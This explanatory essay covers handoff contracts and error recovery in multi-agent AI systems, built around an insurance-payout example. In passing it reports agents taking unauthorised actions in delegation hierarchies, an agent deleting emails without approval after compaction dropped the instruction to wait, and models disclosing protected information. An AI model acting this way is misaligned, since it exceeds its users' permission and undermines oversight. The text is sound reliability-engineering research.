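
In *MasDrift*, single agents, which have no one to hand work to, took unauthorised actions in at most 1% of tasks with any of the five models tested. Hierarchies averaged 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. But single agents completed only about 85% of the tasks, compared with 97% for hierarchies. Networks of equal agents resembled single agents on both measures, so the extra risk seems to come from the layers of delegation rather than the number of agents.

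The coding results are consistent with this. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always read attachments when they worked in their makers' coding tools, where the same agent can read the specification and write the code.

The single agent's advantage depends on its having all the relevant text and acting on it. In a control test by Wang, Goyal and colleagues, GPT-5-mini saw every detail and limit directly but still disclosed protected information in 20 of 48 cases. After a handoff that stated the limit explicitly, it did so in 2 of 48. A short, clear handoff can therefore be safer than a long conversation in which the limits are easy to overlook, although the flagship model disclosed protected information in only 1 of 48 cases when it read the full conversation.

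Agents can also lose facts without talking to anyone. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% of the critical facts they started with when they discussed news topics, and 19.2% over three rounds without any interaction.

Requirements can also be lost during a long task, when an agent's context is nearly full and the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but told it not to act until they approved. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. When they told it to continue after compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number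 of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues raised that share to more than 90% by extracting the user's constraints, storing them separately from the summary and adding them back after compaction.

A single insurance claim fits in one context, so the insurer could avoid most of these losses by giving the whole job to one agent. But the agent that calculates the payout would then also be able to send the money. If the insurer keeps three agents, it needs to record the missing invoice somewhere outside their messages, just as the user's instruction had to be kept outside the summary.

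## Writing a handoff contract

A record of the missing invoice protects the insurer only if software checks for that record before every payment. A handoff contract is the place to require this check and to state everything else the payment agent may rely on. Such contracts are based on a method of writing software that predates today's agents by decades.

### Design by contract

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares a program that calls another piece of software to a customer who hires a courier in Paris. The customer must pay 100 francs and hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg and at most 2 metres in each dimension. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing to a customer whose parcel is too heavy or who hasn't paid.

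In Eiffel, the programming language built around this idea, programmers attach three kinds of condition to their code. A precondition must be true when a routine (a callable piece of software) starts, and the caller is responsible for ensuring it. A postcondition must be true when the routine finishes, and the routine is responsible for ensuring it. An invariant must hold for an object before and after every operation on it. For an insurance policy, one invariant would be that the amount paid never exceeds the annual limit.

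A false precondition means a bug in the caller, and a false postcondition means a bug in the routine. Eiffel Software, the company behind the Eiffel language, also blames the routine for a broken invariant.

The insurer's assessment agent finishes before the payment agent starts, rather than calling it and waiting for an answer. Meyer's article also covers routines that run in sequence, which is safe if the earlier routine's postcondition implies the later one's precondition. In a handoff, what the upstream agent must deliver is therefore its postcondition, and what the downstream agent may assume is its precondition. The downstream agent has to do its job only if that precondition holds.

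| What went wrong | Broken condition | Who has to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The payout doesn't follow the formula | The assessment agent's postcondition | Whoever maintains the assessment agent |
| The assessment agent did everything required, but the payment agent also needs a bank account number | The payment agent's precondition | Whoever wrote the contract, because the two conditions don't fit together |
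| The message is correct, but the payment agent sends EUR 80 | The payment agent's postcondition | Whoever maintains the payment agent |

Meyer adds a "No Hidden Clauses" rule, which entitles a caller to the result if it meets the stated requirements. The contract should therefore list every document the payment agent needs, and the agent may not refuse a claim for lack of a document that isn't listed.

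Meyer's rule against defensive programming is harder to carry over to agents. In defensive programming, every routine rechecks what its caller should already have checked. Meyer opposes this because the extra code makes software more complex and adds new places for bugs, and he wants only one side to be responsible for each condition. This works if a violation is a bug that a programmer can find and remove. But a language model may still break a rule occasionally after months of correct work, so a second check is usually worthwhile for payments. The insurer also needs to run its checks on every claim, whereas Eiffel programmers can switch theirs off in finished software.

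### Required inputs and outputs

The simplest formal contract for agents comes from Mao and colleagues, who define it as

*C* = (name, *I*, *O*),

where *I* is the set of items the agent needs before it starts and *O* is the set it must produce. For the assessment agent, *I* would contain the intake record and *O* the payout. Software can check whether a payout is there, but the definition has no place for a rule about its size, so EUR 760 satisfies it.

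Mao and colleagues combined these contracts with structured messages and a workflow that moves to the next stage only after a verification step. They compared the result with teams built on MetaGPT, a framework for agent teams, and had a language model count the failures in each run.

| Task | Failures with GPT-4.1 nano | Failures with DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 256 → 92 | 112 → 34 |
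| Writing whole programs | 103 → 90 | 67 → 29 |
| Finding security flaws in C/C++ | 78 → 56 | 48 → 44 |
| Finding security flaws in Python | 38 → 20 | 55 → 46 |

Failures fell in all eight comparisons, by 8% to 70%. But the researchers introduced all three changes together, so the contracts' share of the improvement is unknown. They also counted failures in the teams' work, not how many programs were correct.

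### Contracts that allow for recovery

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a much more ambitious definition, *C* = (*P*, *I*, *G*, *R*), where *I* stands for invariants, not inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example for the assessment agent |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | Preconditions, which must hold before the agent starts | The record contains the claim, the deductible and the percentage |
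| *I* | Invariants, which apply to the state at every step | The sum claimed stays the same |
| *G* | Governance policies, which apply to every action | Never order a payment |
| *R* | Recovery, the corrective actions after certain violations | Ask the model to rewrite an impolite explanation |

Invariants and governance policies can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard constraint breaks the contract, but an agent may violate a soft one if it recovers in time.

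Because a language model's behaviour varies, Bhardwaj defines compliance as a probability. An agent (*p*, δ, *k*)-satisfies its contract over a session of fixed length if, given valid preconditions, two statements are true:

- With probability at least *p*, the agent meets every hard constraint at every step.
- With probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft constraints it meets falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within *k* steps.

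With *p* = 0.99, δ = 0.1, *k* = 3 and ten soft constraints, the agent may violate one of the ten at any time. If it violates two, it has three steps to get back to satisfying nine. Each of the two statements must hold in at least 99% of sessions.

Recovery makes a large difference on paper. An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps gets through all of them without a violation only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. If the software repairs 95% of violations, the chance that none remains unrepaired is at least

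1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%.

However, the 37% is the chance of no violation at all, while the 95% allows violations that the software repairs. Repair is good enough for an impolite sentence, which the agent can rewrite before the customer sees it, but not for a payment that has already left the bank, so the payout formula has to be a hard constraint.

### What the drift theorem assumes

Bhardwaj's main theorem concerns drift, *D*, a score from 0 to 1. It combines the agent's rule violations with how far its recent mix of actions differs from that of a compliant agent. The theorem assumes that drift changes over time according to

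d*D* = (α − γ*D*) d*t* + σ d*W*.

The constant α is the rate at which the agent would drift without correction, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ is the size of the random fluctuations *W*. In the long run, *D* varies around an average of α/γ, with a variance of σ²/(2γ). If α is 0.02 and γ is 0.2, the average is 0.1.

This is a standard result about a well-known random process, so it applies to agents only if they behave like that process. The three rates have to stay constant, the correction has to grow in proportion to the drift, and the session has to be long enough for the drift to settle. The condition Bhardwaj emphasises, γ > α, is also very weak, because it ensures only that the average is below 1, which is already the highest score *D* can reach.

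The theorem got limited support when Bhardwaj tested it on four models in 12-turn conversations about personal finance. With GPT-5.2, drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth, so it didn't appear to settle. The test had no drift score for agents without a contract, so it cannot show that contracts reduce drift.

### A contract that seemed to make agents worse

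Bhardwaj's central experiment covered seven models and 420 shorter conversations. Half of the agents had the contract in their prompt and received a correction after a soft violation. The others had neither. A model judge checked each answer against 12 constraints.

| Average across the seven models | With contract | Without contract |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints met | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Soft constraints met | 82.9% | 98.2% |
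| Soft violations per conversation | 6.15 | 0.10 |

Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect" and argues that the contract revealed violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the method, because Bhardwaj also scored agents that had no contract, using the same evaluator and rules. Either the scoring worked as described and the agents with the contract broke more soft rules, or it didn't and the two columns are not comparable. Either way, the figures do not show that contracts improve soft behaviour.

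The results for hard constraints are better, but the gains are small. Compliance rose significantly for two of the seven models, from 83.8% to 88.2% with Mistral Large 3 and from 91.4% to 94.6% with Claude Opus 4.6.

In a further experiment that removed parts of the contract, removing recovery lowered the agents' overall reliability score by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shares of hard and soft constraints the agents met stayed the same to three decimal places on all four models, which is surprising for separate conversations with language models. The score therefore fell because of how it counts recovery.

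The wording of a contract can trigger a content filter when the contract is part of a prompt. Words such as "prohibited" and "session termination" triggered the cloud provider's filter, which blocked 40–60% of legitimate conversations until Bhardwaj softened the wording and chose a less restrictive filter.

### Joining two contracts

The most useful part of Bhardwaj's theory for handoffs is a list of conditions under which two agents' contracts combine into a contract for the chain. The output must have the type the downstream agent expects. The upstream agent's guarantees, together with any rule about the handoff itself, must imply the downstream agent's precondition, as in Meyer's method. If the upstream agent recovers from an error, its corrected output must still be acceptable downstream. In a loan example that violates this last condition, an agent recovers by asking for an applicant's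 data again, and the new data no longer meet the next agent's requirements.

The conditions also require that the downstream agent's rules not forbid anything the upstream agent's rules allow. The insurer breaks this condition on purpose by letting the intake agent enter the sum claimed but not letting the assessment agent change it. Contracts can still work in a team with separate duties, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

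If a chain meets the conditions, its guaranteed probability of success is the product of the agents' probabilities, as in the simplest model of a chain, multiplied by the reliability of each handoff. If three agents are each right 95% of the time, two handoffs that are each 98% reliable lower the figure from about 0.86 to 0.82. The calculation again assumes that the agents fail independently, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that agents running on the same model may not.

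### Agentic Behavior Engineering

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, is more concerned with how an organisation writes and maintains its contracts than with probabilities. A behaviour contract has five parts, (*C*, *I*, *A*, *V*, *G*), and some of the letters change their meaning again:

- *C* is the context: the authority of whoever makes the request, and the evidence the agent needs.
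- *I* is the kind of request or task that starts the work.
- *A* is the set of acceptable outcomes.
- *V* is the procedure for judging the agent's work, with code, a model or both.
- *G* is the set of limits on time, tokens, tool calls and cost, plus absolute prohibitions.

The set *A* matters because an agent often has more than one acceptable response. If the insurer's policy database is down, the assessment agent may ask for the deductible again or refer the claim to a person, but it may not guess.

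Song emphasizes missing evidence. In one example, a program has to supply 600 kW of power from two data centres. One has 400 kW available and the other has no record. A common programming shortcut turns the missing record into zero, so the program reports a 200 kW shortage that may not exist. A version that follows the contract reports insufficient evidence and names the site with no record. When the record does show zero, both versions correctly report the shortage.

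The insurer could make the same mistake with its deductible. If the lookup fails and the agent enters 0, the payout becomes 1,200 × 0.8 = EUR 960, which is EUR 160 too much. Recalculating the payout from the message wouldn't reveal the error, because the message contains the 0. Song therefore requires each piece of evidence to have a status showing whether the lookup succeeded, found nothing, failed or returned outdated data.

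Contracts in this method have different scopes. A system contract covers the result as a whole, such as paying customers what their policies provide. An agent contract covers one agent's work, much like a role charter. An interaction contract covers a delegation or handoff, and Song recommends one wherever responsibility, evidence or permissions change hands. Both of the insurer's handoffs qualify. (A fourth scope governs changes to the agents themselves.)

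The evidence for the method is thin. Song's data-centre example ran as ordinary code without a language model, and a second example, about product reviews, uses invented figures to illustrate the process. Song acknowledges both limits and calls for a controlled study.

### Authority, facts and ownership

Three of Song's rules apply specifically to handoffs. Each rule has its own field in the message, so none depends on an instruction in a prompt.

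Delegation cannot add privileges, so an agent that receives a task may do only what both the delegating agent and the original requester are allowed to do. Software outside the agents works out the permitted actions at every handoff. At the insurer, if the assessment agent counted as the delegator, the payment agent could never pay, because the assessment agent has no permission to pay. The payment agent's authority must instead come from the workflow software, which starts both agents and gives each a different part of the software's permissions.

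The contract requires the upstream agent to list verified facts, unverified hypotheses and known gaps in the evidence separately. The downstream agent may treat a hypothesis as a fact only after checking it independently. Suppose a customer's receipt is blurred and the intake agent thinks it reads EUR 1,200. If the agent enters 1,200 in the record without marking it as a hypothesis, downstream agents won't know it was a guess.

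Every change to the outside world has one named decision owner. Other agents can propose the change but not make it. The assessment agent proposes a payout, and the payment agent decides whether to send it. Song also gives each change an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. If the connection to the bank fails and the payment agent tries again, the bank can avoid paying twice.

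### The contract between assessment and payment

The insurer's contract could look like this. Amounts are in cents, so that the software can work with whole numbers.

```yaml
contract: assessment-to-payment
version: 2.0.0
upstream: assessment_agent
downstream: payment_agent
decision_owner: payment_agent

message:
  claim_id: text
  contract_version: text
  payment_key: text, unique to this payment
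  currency: EUR
  claimed_cents: whole number, at least 1
  deductible_cents: whole number, at least 0
  reimbursement_percent: whole number, 0 to 100
  payout_cents: whole number, 1 to claimed_cents
  sources: document, version and lookup status for each figure
  hypotheses: list of text
  expires_at: date and time

rules:
  R01:
    check: All fields are present and have the right type.
    if_broken: Return the message to the assessment agent.
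  R02:
    check: The contract version is 2.0.0.
    if_broken: Stop and alert the engineers.
  R03:
    check: Every lookup succeeded and every figure matches its source.
    if_broken: Return the claim to the intake agent.
  R04:
    check: >
      payout_cents = round((claimed_cents - deductible_cents)
      * reimbursement_percent / 100)
    if_broken: Return the message to the assessment agent.
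  R05:
    check: The claim file contains no open blocker.
    if_broken: Hold the payment and notify whoever can resolve it.
  R06:
    check: This payment keeps the year's total within the limit.
    if_broken: Hold the payment and ask a claims manager.
  R07:
    check: The message has not expired.
    if_broken: Return it to the assessment agent for a new check.
```

A message with a payout of EUR 760 has the right form. The figure 76,000 is a whole number between 1 and 120,000, and every other field can be correct too. Rule R04 then recalculates the payout:

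(120,000 − 20,000) × 80 / 100 = 80,000.

Since 76,000 is not 80,000, the message goes back to the assessment agent. Other mistakes break different rules:

| Message | Form (R01) | Sources (R03) | Formula (R04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payout of EUR 800 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Deductible subtracted last, payout EUR 760 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Claim misread as EUR 1,250, payout EUR 840 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
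| Failed lookup entered as a deductible of 0, payout EUR 960 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Claim misread as EUR 1,250 and deductible subtracted last, payout EUR 800 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Every message in the table has a valid form, but only one has valid content. The formula alone would miss two of the four bad messages, because it uses whatever figures the message contains. The two errors in the last row cancel out, but the contract detects both.

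The rounding in R04 is easy to forget. At 80% reimbursement, the payout is a whole number of cents only if the claim minus the deductible is a multiple of 5 cents. Without rounding, the rule would reject the correct payout for four out of five possible amounts.

Rule R05 exists because a binding requirement can turn into a caveat in the handoff, as Sun and colleagues found. The software checks the claim file for blockers, so the wording of the assessment agent's message doesn't matter.

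Rule R06 has to run at the moment of payment. Meyer pointed out a similar problem in 1992, where a program can check that a queue has room and another program can fill it before the first one adds its item. Two payment agents that share an annual limit have the same problem, so the software must check the balance and record the payment in one step.

The `sources` field records provenance, meaning where each figure came from. If the assessment agent fills it in, the insurer is relying on the agent's own claim. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) distinguishes self-reported claims like this from attested ones, which someone else has confirmed. R03 is therefore much stronger if the software, rather than the agent, retrieves the policy.

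The two sides can compare version numbers to check that they are using the same rules. Song recommends issuing a new version only when the required behaviour changes, and keeping rule numbers permanent so that an old log entry about R04 still makes sense years later. A principle from Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* helps to decide whether a replacement agent can keep the old contract: it must not require more than its predecessor or deliver less. A new payment agent that also requires a bank verification code would reject messages that used to be valid, so the insurer would have to change the contract and the assessment agent before deploying it.

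The contract covers faults between agents, not mistakes by customers. If a customer enters a negative amount, handling it is part of the intake agent's ordinary job.

### Limits on time and money

A contract can also limit the resources agents use. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper's contract has seven parts, (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ): inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria, and conditions that end the work. When an agent delegates, the budgets it hands out may not total more than its own.

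On 70 programming problems, agents with such a contract used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for agents without one. The agents with a contract solved 52.9% of the problems and those without solved 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The contract also allowed three rounds of revision instead of six, so the token budget may not account for all of the saving.

A token budget cannot stop a single call from exceeding it, because the software receives the call's token count only after the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it.

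The checks add almost no overhead. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, checking a deadline and a budget took 0.45 microseconds, and including the contract made a message 525 bytes longer.

### What a rule cannot express

Each rule in the insurer's contract is a predicate, a statement that is either true or false for the given data. What a predicate can express depends on the language it is written in. *Signed but Not Safe* uses a very small language for handoff requirements. It can state that a whole number equals or is at most a fixed value, or that the sum of several numbers is at most a fixed limit, and it can combine such statements with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". This language can express the annual limit but not the payout formula, because the formula multiplies two values that differ from claim to claim. A program would first have to calculate the 80,000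 and then write the rule "the payout equals 80,000" for that claim.

Richer contract languages have their own risks. Bhardwaj's language allows arithmetic but no loops or arbitrary code, so that nobody can hide a harmful program in a contract. Eiffel's conditions can call any function, and Meyer warns that such a function must not change the data it checks.

Some predicates only look exact, such as Bhardwaj's example rule that an answer's tone score must be at least 0.7. Code can compare the two numbers, but another model has to produce the score, so the rule is only as reliable as that model. R03 has the same problem if the claim form is handwritten, because code can compare the deductible with a database, but someone or something has to read the form to confirm the EUR 1,200.

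An open-ended argument is even harder to check, because no formula shows whether the reasoning is sound. Suppose the assessment agent rejects a claim for water damage and writes a letter to explain why. The contract can require the letter to name a clause of the policy, quote it word for word and mention every document the customer sent. A letter could meet all these requirements and still apply an exclusion for floods to a burst pipe.

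Song would give such questions to a model with a written marking guide and allow it to return "indeterminate", which counts as a failure under safety rules. For rejections, the insurer could instead require a claims manager's approval before the letter goes out. Code can check that the approval exists, but not whether the manager was right. Song doubts that these contracts suit open-ended creative work.

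## What happens when a contract is violated

Every rule in the insurer's contract has an `if_broken` line, because finding an error does not remove it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the log had evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. Agents or software responded to a suspected problem in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

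The study probably makes responses look worse than they are, because it included only failed runs and so left out every case in which a response saved the task. A language model labelled the logs, and the researchers say the obvious next step is to have humans check the labels.

### The possible responses

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Log and continue | The violation does little harm, or the rule is new and may be wrong | Nobody acts on the log |
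| Return for repair | The upstream agent has what it needs to correct its work | Repeated attempts waste money or damage correct work |
| Use a fallback | Another tool or source can do the same job | The substitute is worse and nobody notices |
| Halt | Continuing could cause harm that is hard to reverse | The check stops correct work |
| Refer to a person | The decision needs judgement, authority or missing information | False alarms fill the queue |
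| Undo earlier actions | The action has already happened and has a reliable reverse | The reversal fails or causes new problems |
| Cut off the agent | The same agent or tool keeps failing | A faulty check makes a healthy agent look broken |

Logging violations is suitable when a rule is new, as in the shadow mode of the charter software MAS-Guard, but it is a weak response to a serious error. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe an exercise in which agents responded to a cyberattack. The lead agent isolated the wrong machine. An analyst agent identified the right one and asked for a correction, but the lead replied that it could not authorise a change of target and told the analyst to record the conflict. The researchers call this "detection without consequence".

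A fallback works best for technical faults. *MiroFlow* (2026), a framework for research agents, retries a failed model or tool call and then switches to a backup tool. If the insurer's policy database is down, the intake agent could read a nightly copy of it, as long as the record includes a warning that the copy may be outdated.

### The EUR 760 payout, from detection to referral

Rule R04 recalculates the payout and returns a wrong one to the assessment agent, but it doesn't limit how often this can happen. The insurer could add two lines:

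```yaml
R04:
  if_broken: Return the message to the assessment agent.
  max_repairs: 1
  if_still_broken: Hold the payment and ask a claims manager.
```

The claim for EUR 1,200 would then go through these steps:

1. The assessment agent delivers a payout of EUR 760. The software calculates EUR 800, withholds the message from the payment agent and logs the violation.
2. The software returns the message with the broken rule, the rejected amount, the formula, and the figures to put into it.
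3. The assessment agent calculates again. If it now delivers EUR 800, the software reruns all seven rules, because the repair may have changed another field. The payment agent then sends the money.
4. If the new payout is also wrong, the software holds the payment. A claims manager receives the claim form, the policy, both attempts and the rule.
5. The manager either corrects the payout or finds that the rule is wrong, for example because this customer's policy really does apply the percentage first. In that case, the owner of the contract has to change it.

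The software asks the agent to fix the error instead of changing EUR 760 to EUR 800 itself, even though it already knows the answer. The agent may also have written a letter explaining why the customer gets EUR 760, and silent corrections would hide that the agent keeps making the mistake. One repair attempt is enough for a calculation this simple. If the agent fails twice with the formula in front of it, a third attempt probably won't help.

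### How many repairs to allow

Some agent software sets no limit on repeated calls to models or tools. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could continue making such calls indefinitely. The scan flagged 74 loops, and a manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In one case, the software called the model again for as long as the model kept requesting web searches. The count is a minimum, because the scan finds only loops visible in the code.

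Built-in limits can allow too many retries. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three agent set-ups in which the model decides whether to retry a failed tool call. The set-ups cap only the whole loop, at 40 rounds, 40 turns and 25 steps respectively.

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, let five programming tools make up to ten repairs each, using three low-cost models. The first three or four repairs brought most of the gain, and there was almost no improvement after five to seven. With the simplest tool, the first repair increased the number of completed tasks by 267% on average, the third by 12% and the tenth by 0%. The researchers didn't repeat every run, and stronger models may need fewer attempts.

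An extra attempt is also more useful if the agent learns something new from the rejection. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) varied what two small models saw after a text adventure game rejected a command. The models planned moves in 50 games, with at most four model calls per game.

| Feedback | Games won, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | Games won, Llama 3.1 8B |
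|---|---|---|
| Error message only | 28% | 16% |
| Position of the error and the rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus permitted commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, plus permitted commands, in named fields | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all of the gain came from listing the permitted commands, and the list worked about as well in prose as in a structured format. On a subset of 15 games, models that saw only the error message won no additional games when the limit was raised from four calls to eight. Valid moves can be listed for a game but not for most business tasks. For the insurer's payout, the nearest equivalent is the formula with its inputs. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for repairing failed online services, the software similarly names the violated constraint and allows up to three attempts.

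A failed attempt may itself make the next one worse. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this with a success rate of *p*₀ for the first attempt and a lower rate *p*₁ for later ones, which take place with the failure still in the agent's context. The chance of success within *K* attempts is then

1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1).

One coding agent solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's model matches the 81.2% exactly, but only because Yang chose *p*₁ = 11.3% to fit it. A simpler explanation for the shortfall is that some tasks are too hard for the agent however often it tries. Yang accepts this explanation for two other agents that started afresh on each attempt and had even larger shortfalls.

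Clearing the context before a retry is still easy and sensible. The assessment agent needs the intake record, its rejected answer and the broken rule, but not the whole conversation that led to the mistake.

### When repair damages correct work

A repair can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, give a formula for deciding whether to try. Let *b* be the probability that the current answer is right, α the probability that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and β the probability that it breaks a right one. One more repair changes the expected share of right answers by

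(1 − *b*)α − *b*β,

which is positive only if *b* < α/(α + β).

Suppose 80% of the rejection letters a model judge objects to are fine. If a rewrite fixes a bad letter half the time and spoils a good one 30% of the time, rewriting all of these letters changes the share that are good by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.14 on average, so it does more harm than good. But when R04 rejects EUR 760, the answer is almost certainly wrong, so a repair is unlikely to make it worse.

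Wu and colleagues tested the effect of repairs on school mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen2.5 3B. In a stress test with deliberately mismatched prompts, five compulsory repairs cut accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%. In a more favourable setting, five repairs raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%.

The collapse came from repairing answers whether or not they had passed the check. When the loop stopped as soon as most of the checks accepted an answer, 69.0% of answers were right, about the same as with no repair. The paper's own stopping rule reached 72.2%, not significantly better than no repair. Software should therefore never send back work that has passed, and it should be cautious about sending back work that an unreliable judge has rejected.

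### Checks that come late

In the larger of their two collections, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that errors typically entered 18% of the way through a run, but the visible failure came much later. A check at each handoff can catch such an error before other agents build on it.

Late correction could also cause swings of its own. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models a team whose members revise a shared estimate while a verifier reports how wrong it was some rounds earlier. Leaving out the agents' influence on one another, the error *e* changes according to

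*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *κe*ₜ₋δ,

where *κ* is the strength of the correction and δ is the delay in rounds. Suppose an estimate starts EUR 40 too high and the team subtracts half of the reported error each round. Without a delay, the error shrinks to 20, 10 and 5. With a delay of five rounds, the team keeps reacting to the original EUR 40 after it has already corrected it. The error falls to −90, swings back up to 185 and continues to grow.

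If the delay *δ* is at least one round, the error settles only if *κ* is below 2 sin(π/(4*δ* + 2)). That limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two and 0.28 for five, so a slower verifier has to correct more gently.

The evidence that real agents behave this way is weak. Itkin had six language models estimate numbers. Outside software calculated the delayed correction, and the prompt told the agents to follow it. In five of the six models, the estimates varied significantly more with a five-round delay than with no delay. This shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction, but the experiment imposed the correction rule on them. A separate study with 400 factual questions and a language model as verifier did not show whether the delay made errors more or less variable, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

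The insurer avoids the problem for a single claim because its software checks the payout before the payment agent sees it. If the insurer audited payouts once a month instead, it would find the EUR 760 only after the customer had received the money.

### Undoing actions

Many agent frameworks can restore an agent to an earlier saved state. This resets what the agent knows but does not undo its actions in the outside world. It also fails when the cause of the error is older than the saved state. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agents would have repeated the error.

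Restoring an agent to an earlier state can add a new error. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that an agent restored to a point before an irreversible action repeated the action in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without the restore. The restored agent has no record of having acted, and it may write the second request differently, so the receiving system doesn't detect the duplicate. The insurer's workflow software should therefore create the payment key, store it outside the agent and reuse it after any restart.

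The usual way to reverse an outside effect is a compensating action, such as cancelling a flight after booking it. Database engineers call a series of steps with such reversals a saga. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply the idea to agents. Suppose an agent has booked a flight and a hotel, and then the car booking fails:

1. The software has logged every tool call with its inputs and results.
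2. It retries the car booking if the fault looks temporary.
3. It asks a language model for an alternative tool.
4. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log, cancelling the hotel and then the flight.
5. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

The four researchers, three of whom work for the software company WSO2, report that on complex problems their system was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in running time and token use than recovery methods in which a language model plans the repair. *SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system for multi-agent workflows, also reverses steps with compensating transactions. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, in which an undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions and reverts them.

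If Perera and colleagues' software can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. An insurer should assume the opposite, because a wrong bank transfer is harmful and hard to reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying every action in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group.

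The same payment can fall into different groups depending on the error. If the insurer owed EUR 800 and paid EUR 760, it can send another EUR 40, but if it paid EUR 960 after a failed lookup, it has to ask the customer to return EUR 160. Reversals are also harder when several agents work at once, because cancelling one payment changes the remaining annual limit, and another agent may already have refused a claim based on the old balance.

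*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) called for shared systems to void or undo agents' actions, such as mistaken financial transactions. More than a year later, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found rollback to be the most neglected capability in the research it covered.

### Cutting off an agent that keeps failing

A circuit breaker is software that stops calling an agent or tool after a set number of failures. *MANTA* (2026), a system that adapts the structure of agent teams, ends an agent's tool use for a stage after three consecutive failures of the same tool, or two for a search tool. The team drops only that agent's contribution and continues.

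The insurer can't continue without an assessment, so its circuit breaker would have to send new claims to people and alert the engineers. The breaker also needs a rule for when to reset, and it depends on the contracts being correct. If someone removed the rounding from R04, the software would reject correct payouts, and the breaker would soon cut off an agent that was working correctly.

In a test of the contract-checking system *Maat*, a circuit breaker never tripped in a healthy workflow and always tripped when the researcher made an agent fail persistently. Stopping that agent cost about 37% less than letting it continue. Healthy workflows and persistent failures are the two easiest cases, and the breaker caused much more trouble in the system's main experiment.

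### How Maat works

Uliana Elina of SynWe Group published the *Maat* study in 2026 and a corrected version that September. Her company sells the system and keeps part of it closed, including the order in which it evaluates rules and how they are configured. Outsiders can inspect the published results and some of the code but cannot reproduce every decision.

The software checks each handoff against an "anchor", a versioned record of what the workflow may do. It contains authorised values such as payout limits, approved suppliers and permitted discounts. No language model takes part in the checks, so the same handoff, anchor and settings always produce the same verdict. The system has seven gates, with business rules on top of them:

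| Gate | Purpose |
|---|---|
| G1 | Check the workflow's plan |
| G2 | Check that each handoff is complete and well formed |
| G3 | Decide how thoroughly to check |
| G4 | Check that agents keep to their roles |
| G5 | Monitor whether agents are still working properly |
| G6 | Cut off agents that keep failing |
| G7 | Check that names and values stay the same across handoffs |

The software can run in three modes. "Off" runs no checks and serves as the baseline for comparison. "Warn" records violations but lets the work continue. "Intervene" stops or redirects the work after a serious violation.

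Elina tested the three modes in 522 trials, split equally among them, on six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each. Every agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. She corrupted data that the agents would trust, such as a price or a customer's identity, because capable models often resist a direct instruction to make a mistake. Code scored each run on seven checks.

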